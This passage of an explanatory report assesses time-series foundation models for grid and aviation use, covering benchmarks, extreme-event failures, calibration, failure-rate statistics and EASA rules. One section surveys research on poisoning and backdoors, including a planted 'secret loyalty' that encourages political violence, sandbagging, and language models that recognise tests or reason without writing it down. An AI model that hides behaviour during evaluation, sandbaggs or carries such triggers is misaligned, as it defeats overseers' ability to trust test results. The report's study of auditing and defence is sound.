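| Auto-ARIMA (statistical) | 4.638 | 4.177 | 8.782 |
| CING-LEAR (designed for prices) | 4.202 | 3.823 | 7.620 |
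| Average of Chronos-2 with covariates and CING-LEAR | 3.922 | 3.555 | 7.220 |

The two TimesFM-2.5 rows show how an average can hide the errors that cause harm. Over all hours, covariates appear to make no difference, and a statistical test found no significant gain from them. But they cut the error by 14% during spikes and raised it by 4% in the other nine-tenths of the year. An operator that looked only at the first column would leave out the covariates and lose accuracy when prices were most extreme.

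Pan and Ezzat conclude that time-series foundation models (TSFMs) generally beat the statistical and deep-learning baselines, but their table supports this less clearly than they suggest. Auto-ARIMA, which also received covariates, had a lower average error than six of the eight TSFM variants. CING-LEAR nearly matched the best TSFM and did slightly better during spikes, though Ezzat helped develop it. Averaging the two models' forecasts gave the best result in every column, so an operator may not have to choose between a TSFM and its existing method.

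Auto-ARIMA had a different problem that its average error did not show. Its pinball loss at the 0.01 quantile was 22.97, compared with 0.16 for Chronos-2 with covariates. A loss that large almost certainly means that the predicted quantile was far too low, by about 2,300 price units on average. The cause is probably the logarithm-like transformation that Pan and Ezzat applied to prices before fitting, because reversing it can stretch the tails enormously. They instead take the loss as a sign that statistical methods struggle to capture sudden price falls. If the transformation is the cause, a different one might fix the baseline, and Hyndman recommends this kind of check.

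### The preregistered Nordic comparison

A tester who tries several baselines, periods and measures can usually find a combination that favours the preferred model. Preregistration prevents this by fixing the choices in advance. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* is a recent example. Before producing any forecasts from the foundation models, the researcher published a timestamped record of the design, the analysis code and the smallest difference the test could reliably detect.

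The study forecasts carbon intensity, the grams of CO₂ emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity, for the next 96 hours. It compares three TSFMs with two published baselines: SARIMA, a seasonal statistical model, and GBM, a machine-learning method. The hold-out after Timestral's release has only 14 daily origins, so the researcher added a larger test on 2025, where contamination is possible. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) over the nine zones.

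| Forecaster | 2025, 361 origins | After release, 14 origins |
|---|---|---|
| Timestral, 5 million parameters | 6.253 | 8.415 |
| Timestral, 209 million parameters | 6.213 | 8.005 |
| Chronos-2 | 6.395 | 8.494 |
| SARIMA | 7.561 | 9.332 |
| GBM | 7.347 | 9.223 |

The TSFMs were ahead in both periods, and beat SARIMA in all nine zones in 2025. In the hold-out they led by 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points, and four of the six comparisons were statistically significant by the usual standard. But the researcher reported all six as "not determined", because the leads were below the preregistered minimum of 2.989 points. The minimum was that high because there were only 14 origins and the forecasts overlapped. Each forecast covers 96 hours and a new one starts every day, so consecutive forecasts share 72 hours.

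Some of the hold-out data was also less informative than it looked. In one zone, the carbon intensity stayed at 24.0 throughout, so every forecaster except GBM had zero error. In another, 54.5% of the "actual" values had been filled in where data was missing. The researcher had noticed the gaps before running the TSFMs and had preregistered a second analysis without the affected zones, which gave similar results.

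Preregistration doesn't ensure that the baselines are strong. The researcher used both baselines exactly as published, so they weren't weakened to favour the TSFMs. But the baselines' parameters for the 2025 test came from data ending in December 2023, and the fitting procedure for SARIMA in one zone stopped after a single step. A better-tuned statistical method might narrow the TSFMs' lead over these two baselines.

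Registration also can't rule out that someone had already tried the forecasts, since the models and the 2025 data were public by then. Logging forecasts before the outcome is known removes that doubt. The study's prospective log timestamps a hash of each day's forecasts, records missed days as lost and never fills them in later, so nobody can replace a bad forecast or drop an inconvenient day unnoticed. Before its own live test, the grid operator could register the baseline, the definition of a severe cold day and the number of missed peaks that would disqualify the model.

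### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

The clearest evidence that a gap in training data can cause a dangerous error comes from weather forecasting. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained the AI weather model FourCastNet on altered versions of global weather data from 1979 to 2015. They trained five models on each version, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023. They measured a cyclone's strength by its central air pressure, which is lower in stronger storms.

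| Samples removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| None | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| All with tropical pressure below 988 hPa, roughly Categories 3 to 5 (a quarter of the data) | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa, when Category 5 means below 970 |
| The same number at random, keeping all strong cyclones | About as good as with all the data |
| Strong cyclones in the western Pacific only | Some skill in the western Pacific |
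| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only | Some skill in the North Atlantic |

The random removal shows that the models failed because strong cyclones were missing, not because they had less data. Without those examples, the models predicted strengths closer to those in their training data for every storm. When Sun and colleagues started the forecast from a cyclone stronger than any in the training data, the models predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, they predicted a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in the forecast indicated that it was wrong.

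Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem, because the models trained without strong cyclones matched the others on global weather, tropical weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strong ones. A TSFM developer who deletes extreme winter peaks as outliers could create a similar gap by accident, and the model's benchmark scores might not change. This is an analogy, since FourCastNet is only one model and a TSFM that rescales each series may behave differently. But *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues, 2025) also reports that a TSFM's zero-shot ability depends strongly on the domains in its pretraining data.

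Later work supports the main finding. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared several AI models with the leading European physics-based model. Most of the AI models were better on average, but the physics-based model was better at forecasting record heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, as if their forecasts were softly capped near the old record.

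A model that always forecasts extremes would do well on any test restricted to extreme outcomes. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared the models on cases where the forecast, rather than the outcome, broke the record, and the physics-based model still did better. A grid operator that scores a model on the coldest days should likewise check the days on which the model predicted very high load.

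Training data on similar events elsewhere can partly make up for a lack of local examples. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, studied the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024. It dropped about 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, while the highest figure for the area in the training data was 33 mm. GraphCast, another AI model, predicted over 50 mm five days ahead. When the researchers fine-tuned it on data with rainfall from similar storms in other regions capped at 30 mm, its forecast for Dubai fell to just above 30 mm, though its global accuracy barely changed. A TSFM trained on grids with harsher winters might therefore cope with this operator's first severe winter. But such examples are not always enough. GraphCast predicted only 30 to 60 mm for five storms of more than 90 mm, even though its training data included one of 126 mm.

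Newer models have improved unevenly. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) used 178 cyclones to test three models that produce a range of possible outcomes. Google's FGN forecast the storm's position better than the European physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms compared in 2025, but FGN still tended to underestimate peak winds and had calibration errors.

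In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) trained their model on both global weather records and a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, because the global records are too coarse to capture a cyclone's peak winds. The model's forecasts of path, strength and size were as accurate as those that leading operational models make a day or more closer to the event. The cyclone database takes up about 10 megabytes, compared with 20 terabytes for the global data, so a small amount of the right data can correct a serious weakness if someone knows what is missing.

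### Intervals under stress

Published tests of TSFM intervals are fairly encouraging. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) found that five TSFMs were better calibrated than two baselines and were not consistently too confident or too cautious. In the Nordic hold-out, the TSFMs' 90% intervals contained 90.5% to 92.1% of outcomes. But that hold-out covered two weeks in October, and in the Danish electricity test in early January, pretrained models' intervals contained too few outcomes.

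*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) points out that conclusions about calibration can depend on the horizon, on how a model represents its forecasts and on how testers combine the results. Suppose that 90% intervals contain 92% of outcomes in ordinary hours and 52% in the 5% of hours with severe cold. The overall figure is

$$0.95 \times 92\% + 0.05 \times 52\% = 90\%.$$

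The intervals look perfect overall, but they miss the actual value nearly half the time when the operator most needs its reserve. Intervals can also look perfect overall if they are too wide for the next few hours and too narrow for tomorrow evening.

The operator can use its own recent errors to correct the prediction intervals. If 15% of outcomes in the past 200 days fell outside their intervals, it widens the intervals by the smallest margin that would have reduced this to 10%. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2026) covers this kind of adjustment, called recalibration, along with others. The margin is reliable only while errors resemble those of the past 200 days, so a margin calculated in autumn may be too small for the first severe cold spell.

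### Missing and faulty readings

Many TSFMs accept gaps in the history and treat missing values as unobserved. *t0* (2026), which introduces a TSFM of that name, measures how much these gaps degrade forecasts from t0, Chronos-2 and TiRex. The researchers hid 10% to 75% of the history, as scattered points or as continuous blocks like those a broken sensor would leave, and compared each model's score with its score on the complete history.

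Contrary to expectation, scattered gaps in the data increased errors more than continuous blocks of missing values did, for all three models and at every rate of missing data. The models process the history in patches, or short segments. Scattered gaps damage every patch, whereas a block destroys only a few. In the worst case, a dataset of COVID deaths with 75% of its values missing at random, errors rose to 4.4 times their normal level for Chronos-2, 5.7 times for TiRex and 6.5 times for t0. Errors barely changed on high-frequency operational series, which are the most similar to grid load. The operator should test both patterns through its whole software pipeline, because the software may fill gaps with zeros, which the model would treat as real values.

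Wrong values can be much more harmful than missing ones. *TS-Fault* (2026) tested 21 forecasting models on data with structural faults, some of which altered a series' normal rhythm or its relationship to other series. TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai were among the best on clean data, with mean squared errors of 0.52 to 0.68. On faulty data, their errors averaged 153 to 166, the three highest of all the models. The paper suggests that these models rely on patterns learned in pretraining and can't adapt when a fault changes those patterns. Averages that large may come mostly from a few extreme forecasts, so an operator should look at the individual failures. A range check might catch the worst forecasts before they affect the reserve.

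Small changes to the input can also matter if an attacker designs them to disturb the forecast as much as possible. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* that TSFMs were consistently vulnerable to such adversarial changes. Ordinary meter noise is random and will usually do less damage. An auditor could test for both by first adding random errors within the meters' stated accuracy, then searching within the same limits for the combination of errors that lowers the evening forecast most.

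### How much a clean record can prove

Suppose the operator tests the model for a year and it never fails, where a failure means that load exceeds the forecast by more than the reserve. The true failure rate $p$ could still be above zero. If the $n$ trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

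The approximation works well when $n$ is large. The answer depends heavily on what counts as a trial.

| One trial | Number in the year | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| An hour | 8,760 | 0.034% of hours |
| A day | 365 | 0.8% of days |
| A severe cold spell | 5 | 45% of cold spells |

The first row assumes independent hourly errors. The second row applies if a wrong temperature forecast makes the whole day's load forecast too low. Both rows are compatible with about three failures a year, but in the second each failure can last all day. Actual performance is probably between the two, or worse than the second if errors also persist from one day to the next.

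The third row matters most for safety. A model that did not fail in any of five severe cold spells could still fail in almost half of future ones. A full year of successful forecasts adds very little evidence about how the model performs in severe cold, because most of those forecasts were for ordinary days.

Proving that a failure is rare takes far longer than most tests last. If the operator wants no more than one failing day in ten years, it must show a failure rate below 1 in 3,650, which takes about 11,000 independent days, or 30 years, without a failure. In a test of n days, a single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to 4.7/n, or 1.3% for a one-year test. The calculation also assumes that future conditions resemble those in the test, which is doubtful over 30 years of new heat pumps and data centres.

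Older winters supply more cold spells, but the model may have trained on them. If the operator finds ten severe cold spells in its archive and the model passes all of them, the model could still fail in up to 26% of such spells, even if none of the ten were in the training corpus. With one severe spell every two years, a 26% failure rate would mean a failure about every eight years. For rarer failures, the operator has to rely on other protection, such as run-time monitors or extra reserve.

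By the same arithmetic, stress tests are very good at finding faults that are common under particular conditions. A model that fails in half of all severe cold spells has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of handling ten of them without failing. The versions of FourCastNet trained without strong cyclones underestimated Category 5 storms so consistently that testing them on a handful of those storms would have exposed a fault that years of ordinary weather would not.

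## Faults that ordinary tests miss

Stress tests work when the tester knows which conditions to try. Severe cold is an obvious choice for a grid operator, but some faults appear only under conditions that nobody would think of. Others may not appear during testing if the model can distinguish tests from real use.

### Errors, poisoning, backdoors and test recognition

An accidental data error is an unintended mistake in the training data, such as gigawatts labelled as megawatts. In poisoning, somebody deliberately adds or changes training records to change the model. Ordinary tests will often reveal poisoning that is meant only to make the model less accurate.

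A backdoor is much harder to find, because the model misbehaves only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Poisoned data can create a backdoor. A dishonest developer, or someone who redistributes altered weights, can also train one in directly.

Numerical forecasters and language models can both have any of these faults, but test recognition is mainly a problem for language models. A language model reads text, so an artificial-looking task can reveal that it is being tested, and it may then behave differently than it would in service. A TSFM receives only numbers, and if the operator tests it on load histories from normal operation, the inputs contain no sign of a test. Operators still have this problem if they forecast with a language model or let one act on the forecasts.

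### Why a backdoor can leave test scores unchanged

Let $q$ be the share of test inputs that contain the trigger, and let $E_{\text{clean}}$ and $E_{\text{trigger}}$ be the model's average errors without and with it. The test score is

$$E = (1-q)\,E_{\text{clean}} + q\,E_{\text{trigger}}.$$

If no test input contains the trigger, the average test error doesn't depend on the model's error when the trigger is present. Even if one input in 10,000 contained the trigger and the error on that input rose from 600 MW to 6,000 MW, the average would rise by only about 0.5 MW.

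The trigger is also unlikely to occur by chance. Suppose the trigger is six consecutive hourly readings, each at a level seen one time in twenty. If the readings were independent, that combination would appear about once in 64 million hours, or 7,300 years. A large network can learn a separate response to such a rare pattern while barely changing its other outputs.

### How many poisoned records an attacker needs

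In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training corpus, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, poisoning the largest corpora would take an impractical number of documents, so size seemed to protect large language models. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on corpora that each contained 100, 250 or 500 documents linking a trigger to gibberish.

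With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but the attack failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training text, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. Similarly, in fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

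The backdoor that Souly and colleagues studied made the model produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour to teach. They did not test whether it would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a product. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German.

Models probably need more poisoned data to learn more complicated behaviour. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned language models to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, that would benefit one politician. The models did this only when the user already held extreme views that favoured that politician. They learned an ordinary fixed trigger within 1,000 examples, but took much longer to learn this "secret loyalty".

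Their results also support the idea that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. They cut the poisoned share of the training data from 12.5% to 3.125% but kept the number of times the model saw poisoned examples at about 48,000. At all three shares, the behaviour appeared in 55.5% to 64.5% of the conversations meant to activate it.

### Demonstrations on forecasting models

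Researchers have planted backdoors in forecasting models too. *BACKTIME* (2024) first demonstrated this on forecasts of several related series. *BadTime* (2025) extended such attacks from 12-step forecasts to 720-step ones. With hourly readings, 12 steps would end before the grid operator's next day, which begins 14 hours after the forecast, while 720 steps would cover 30 days. *Mind the Intention* (2026) is closest to the operator's situation because it studies forecasts that drive decisions in electricity distribution networks. It covers transformer forecasters but not those based on language models.

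*Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind one version of the attack. The attacker has full access to the training dataset but doesn't know which model the victim will train on it. The trained model must stay accurate on clean inputs, and the trigger must later appear in its input.

Those assumptions describe a company that downloads a poisoned dataset and trains its own forecaster. They fit a TSFM less well, because an outsider who altered one public dataset would control only a small part of the corpus, though a dishonest developer could alter any of it. The result for language models suggests that a small part could be enough, but 250 documents can't be converted into a number of time series, and nobody appears to have measured the equivalent for a TSFM.

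The attacker must also get the trigger into the operator's data. Securing the meter readings would make this harder, although a model that accepts weather forecasts or other covariates has more inputs to protect. *TimeGuard* (2026) proposes a defence applied while a forecaster is training, so a TSFM developer could try it but an operator with only the finished weights could not.

### Whether an interface is enough for an audit

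*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that auditors need to do more than send a model inputs and see its outputs. Good results on the inputs an auditor tries are weak evidence of how the model will behave on others. With the weights, auditors can calculate which changes to an input would affect the output most, examine the values inside the network, and fine-tune the model to bring out behaviour that it normally doesn't show. With the training data and development records, they can look for the cause of a fault and aim tests at it.

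*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats the ability to query a model through an interface as the minimum access an audit needs. It argues that queries work on any kind of model, show how the system itself behaves, and carry fewer risks than stronger forms of access. The paper does not settle when an auditor needs more than this.

In several studies relevant to the dispute, researchers planted faults in models and asked auditors to find them. The faults in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) involved sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. *AuditBench* (2026) is a set of 56 language models that covers 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, planted errors in numerical models that predict how stroke patients will fare.

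| Study | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lamerton and Roger | Queries | No detections unless the auditor knew the politician's name, then at most 17% of attempts |
| Lamerton and Roger | Training data | A screening model picked out poisoned examples, but less precisely as they became rarer |
| *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* | Queries | One of five models classified correctly |
| *AuditBench* | Queries, with or without weights | Query tools did best overall, and access to the weights helped on some models |
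| Liu and Yang | Queries | Planted error found in 69 of 72 runs |

The secret loyalty was hard to find even with a strong hint. Auditors who knew what kind of user would activate it, but not which politician it favoured, detected nothing in 150 attempts on each model. An automated auditor that knew both facts raised false alarms: it drew loyal-looking behaviour from the smallest trained model in 40% of audits and from the untrained original in 70%. Lamerton and Roger tested only queries, not methods that use the weights, so their study does not show whether those methods would have found the loyalty.

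The sandbagging study offers some evidence that deeper access helps. Reading the models' internal activations worked better than queries, as did training the models further on tasks like those in the test. But the researchers already knew the answers when they did this analysis. The blinded result is also based on only five models, and an auditor who guessed would do that badly or worse about one time in five.

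*AuditBench* gives evidence that access to a model's weights does not always give auditors an advantage. Its auditors were AI agents, and raw readings from inside the networks were too long and noisy for them to use without several rounds of filtering. How hard a model was to audit also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained it.

Liu and Yang's study comes closest to an audit of a numerical forecaster. They trained eight clean models on data from a large stroke trial and made 24 copies with one error each. Each error was either a predicted risk that was too low for one group of patients, a risk factor with its effect reversed, or a sudden jump in predicted risk at an arbitrary value. The language model GPT-6 Astra acted as the auditor and could only send inputs and read predictions. It missed only the smallest reversal, in all three runs on that copy. A script written to look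 for these three kinds of error found all 24.

One of the errors the auditor found affected only the 1% of patients who were unconscious. The auditor didn't need a large sample of these patients, because it could set that input itself and see what changed. But each clinical model had only 25 named inputs, whereas a time-series foundation model (TSFM) can have a history of 2,048 readings. A backdoor's trigger might be a pattern across several of those readings, so an auditor can't test every possibility. The study is therefore encouraging about finding broad errors, such as low forecasts in severe cold, but provides little evidence about finding backdoors.

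An AI auditor's reports need a lot of checking. GPT-6 Astra reported an average of 10 problems in each flawed model and 17.3 in each clean one. Of the reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the preset test. Most of those described real but small effects, but 15% of all checkable reports described something the researchers could not find in the model. Access to the weights barely improved the auditor's description of two clean neural networks, but Liu and Yang did not test whether it helped to find errors.

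Casper and colleagues seem right about narrow, hidden triggers, but queries can be enough to find broad errors in a model with few inputs. Nobody appears to have run a comparable blinded test on a TSFM. The grid operator could commission one in which an engineer fine-tunes known faults into several copies of the model and mixes them with clean copies. The auditor's detection rate would show how far to trust a report that finds no faults. That rate might be too optimistic, because *AuditBench* cautions that behaviour added by fine-tuning may be easier to find than behaviour that emerges more diffusely.

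### When a model recognises the test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests language models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

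In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its thoughts.

A model that considers this possibility may still reject it, or behave in the same way regardless. But if its behaviour does change, a passed test loses much of its value. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of episodes when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it never suspected a test, its chance of getting through 100 episodes without misbehaving would be $0.8^{100}$, or about 1 in 5 billion. If it suspects a test in 96% of episodes, it misbehaves in only 0.8% of them, and the chance of a clean record is

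$$(1 - 0.04 \times 0.20)^{100} \approx 45\%.$$

Tests can also overstate how often a model misbehaves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about how they were being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in use, so the scores have some value for comparing models, but they are less reliable for estimating how often a model will misbehave.

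Reading a model's written reasoning may not reveal every case in which it recognises a test. Taylor and colleagues also found that GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best. A model that can do this could presumably also work out that it is being tested without writing that down. Anthropic acknowledges in its risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, as Kumari recounts in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

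In July 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised Anthropic's argument that its assessment of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, would have caught serious misalignment. Redwood accepts Anthropic's overall conclusion, largely because of prior beliefs, but argues that much of the evidence for the assessment's reliability is weak. A hospital that receives a clean result from a supplier should likewise ask how often the assessment detects a model known to be bad.

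More realistic tests help. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes a method that replays real, anonymised conversations and has the new model write the next reply. When the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed significantly between versions, the method correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests. When asked, a model identified the standard tests as tests at least 98.9% of the time. OpenAI cautions that replays of tasks involving software tools can still look artificial, because another model has to simulate the tools' responses. A grid operator that tests a TSFM on recorded load avoids this difficulty, since the model's forecast does not affect the history it receives.

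### How far provenance, weights and tests reduce the risks

Data provenance helps most with accidental errors, if the developer's records describe units, gap filling and the treatment of outliers. A list of sources can also show which datasets an outsider could have altered. It can't reveal a few planted records, and a valid training certificate doesn't rule them out.

Poisoned documents are hard to find even with full access to the corpus. If all the documents in Souly and colleagues' largest standard corpus were as long as the poisoned ones, it would contain about 155 million. An auditor would need to sample about 1.9 million at random for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 250 poisoned documents. A screening program could check them all, but if it wrongly flagged one clean document in 1,000, it would produce about 155,000 false alarms. Knowing the data's provenance probably helps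 even less with test recognition, which need not come from any particular record.

Inspecting the weights gives an auditor better ways to search for a trigger, but no current method can certify that a model has none. An operator with access to the weights could also fine-tune a TSFM on its own load data. This might weaken a backdoor, as further training on clean data did for one of the language-model backdoors, but it is untested, and the operator would have to repeat its other tests on the modified model.

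Behavioural tests are the best protection against faults that appear under conditions the operator can name, whatever caused them. They give very little protection against faults with an unknown trigger, and for language models their value depends on whether the model behaves the same way when it detects signs of a test. For the grid operator, accidental errors are probably the greater risk. The published backdoors need an attacker who can influence both the training data and the readings the model receives in service, whereas a developer can delete a winter's peaks from the data without meaning any harm.

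## What aviation, medical and EU rules ask for

How much an applicant must find out about a pretrained model depends partly on the regulator. Aviation and medical regulators are still working out their approach, and most of what they have published on the subject is not binding. The EU's AI Act is binding, but its duties take effect in stages.

### EASA's learning assurance

Engineers check conventional aircraft software by tracing each line of code back to a requirement. This doesn't work for a neural network, because its behaviour comes from data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed learning assurance, a set of objectives for a model's data, training and testing. Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper*, from March 2024, contains these objectives, but EASA does not present it as definitive or detailed guidance.

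The objectives can still become requirements in a particular project. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, an extra requirement for designs that existing rules don't adequately cover. It asks applicants to comply with each applicable objective in the paper's first issue (2021).

The first demand is traceability. Suppose an aircraft maker trains its own model to forecast engine oil temperature from flight recordings. It has to trace every training file back to the source recordings, through any intermediate files, and show that each operation is reproducible. If an engineer converted Fahrenheit to Celsius, averaged one-second readings into ten-second ones and capped the outliers, another engineer should be able to repeat all three steps. If the data comes from outside the company, the maker may start the trace at a later stage, but it must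 explain how the source was managed before then.

EASA also wants test data to be independent of the training data. For safety-related uses, the two sets should share no data points, although EASA might accept some overlap at low criticality, where a failure would do little harm. Read literally, this rule would miss rescaled copies such as Elecdemand and indirect leakage from other series.

The data must also be complete and representative of the operating domain. One method EASA suggests is to divide the domain into cells and count the data points in each. Eight parameters, such as altitude and air temperature, with ten bands each give 100 million cells, so most will be empty. EASA also asks for test coverage of all pairs of parameters. If that means every combination of bands from two different parameters, there are only 2,800 to cover. The aircraft maker can count test flights in this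 way, but not the contents of a corpus it has never seen.

### Why the generalisation guarantee is hard to give

The third major demand is a quantified limit on how much worse the model could perform in service than in development. EASA's example comes from statistical learning theory. It uses the VC dimension $d$, which measures how flexible a family of models is. Formally, $d$ is the size of the largest set of cases that the family can fit whatever yes-or-no answers those cases have. For $n$ training samples, the gap $G$ between the error rates in training and in service satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

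$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d \ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

A network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of weights, so $10^8$ is a plausible figure for one with 100 million weights, and perhaps a low one. With $10^9$ training samples and $\delta = 0.05$, the calculation goes as follows:

1. $2n/d = 20$, and $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$.
2. $d \ln(2n/d) \approx 3.0 \times 10^8$. The other term, $\ln(1/0.05)$, is also about 3.0, which is negligible here.
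3. Dividing by $10^9$ gives 0.30, and the square root is about 0.55.

If the model made the wrong yes-or-no decision in 1% of training cases, the bound would guarantee only that it is wrong in fewer than 56% of cases in service, which is a weaker guarantee than the 50% error rate expected from a coin toss. To reduce the gap between the training error rate and the bound to one percentage point, the developer would need about 12 trillion independent samples, more than 30 times the number of Wikipedia values that the first TimesFM was trained on. EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too large for neural networks without an unreasonable amount of training data.

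The bound also assumes that the training samples come from the conditions in which the model will work. A model pretrained on shop sales and web traffic does not meet this assumption when an aircraft maker uses it on engine temperatures, so even a tight bound would not apply.

EASA also allows bounds based on test data, which don't depend on the model's complexity. A standard one is Hoeffding's inequality. For a model fixed before the test and $n$ independent test cases from the operating domain, the error rate in service exceeds the measured rate by no more than

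$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. At 95% confidence, 10,000 test flights give a margin of 1.2 percentage points and 365 give 6.4. The aircraft maker could calculate this without knowing how the developer trained the model, as long as the training data did not include or reveal the test flights.

A limit on the average error rate can still allow a dangerous fault. With a margin of 1.2 points, the model could fail on every flight in a condition that affects 1% of flights. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) argues that testing alone can't meet EASA's objectives, because no finite test set covers a very large range of inputs. Researchers have therefore turned to formal verification, which proves mathematically that a network has some property for every input in a given range. EASA considers this promising but says current methods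 appear to work only locally, around particular inputs.

### Using a model that somebody else trained

Issue 02 allows applicants to use off-the-shelf models, including open-source ones. Applicants must first assess whether the model's intended behaviour, operating domain, performance and documentation suit the new use. They must also identify and deactivate any functions they won't use.

EASA's objectives then differ between a model used as supplied and one that the applicant trains further.

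| Objective | Applicant's own model | Off-the-shelf model | Model the applicant fine-tunes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data management, including traceability | Training, validation and test data | Test data only | Data sets for fine-tuning and testing |
| Evidence about training | Applicant's records | Supplier's documentation, if adequate | Applicant's records of the fine-tuning |
| Generalisation guarantee | Applicant provides it | Supplier's documentation, if adequate | Applicant provides it |
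| Tests of performance and robustness | Applicant runs them | Applicant runs them, with some exceptions | Applicant runs them |

The exceptions are for models that come with software already verified on a particular computer.

An applicant therefore does not have to trace the whole pretraining corpus of an off-the-shelf model. But if the supplier's documentation is inadequate, the objectives on training apply in full, and the applicant probably can't meet them all. One is to provide evidence that the training process is reproducible, which an applicant with only the weights can't do because it can't repeat the training.

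The test data must also be independent of the training data. An applicant that can't search the training corpus to check this has to rely on the developer's statements or use data recorded after the model's release. Applicants therefore still need to know something about the training data, despite EASA's waiver for it.

The approach also suits single-purpose models better than foundation models. EASA assumes that developers generally train a model for a specific task and a defined operating domain, so the applicant can compare that domain with the new one. A time-series foundation model (TSFM) has no such domain because its developer had no particular use in mind. If the aircraft maker fine-tunes the model on data from its own engines, it can trace that data, but Issue 02 does not explain how the applicant should assess what the model learned from the original corpus.

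### EASA's proposals from 2025 and 2026

On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which would turn much of this work into detailed specifications. EASA describes it as a response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A second proposal would then connect the specifications to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA (2026) still described NPA 2025-07 as a proposal in September 2026, so it was not yet in force.

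EASA explains in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the proposal would require data traceability, independence between data sets, and test data that represents the conditions of use. At first, the proposal would also limit how critical a function an AI system can perform. EASA does not explain in its public summaries how the proposal would treat a pretrained model. EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, base the work on Issue 02, so Issue 02's treatment of off-the-shelf models is a reasonable guide to EASA's thinking.

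In June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which is also not binding. It extends the guidance to more advanced automation and more AI techniques, and the consultation closed on 12 August (EASA, 2026). *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a personal blog post on the opening chapters, reports that the proposal would allow off-the-shelf models such as large language models, under strict limits on criticality and with careful performance evaluation. An applicant should check that reading against the paper itself. If that reading is right, an aircraft maker might get approval to use a pretrained model for maintenance advice long before it could use one to control an engine.

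Some ground-based uses may need less evidence. EASA suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. Having an engineer inspect only the parts that a model flags does not meet this condition, because nobody checks the parts it does not flag.

### The FDA's discussion paper

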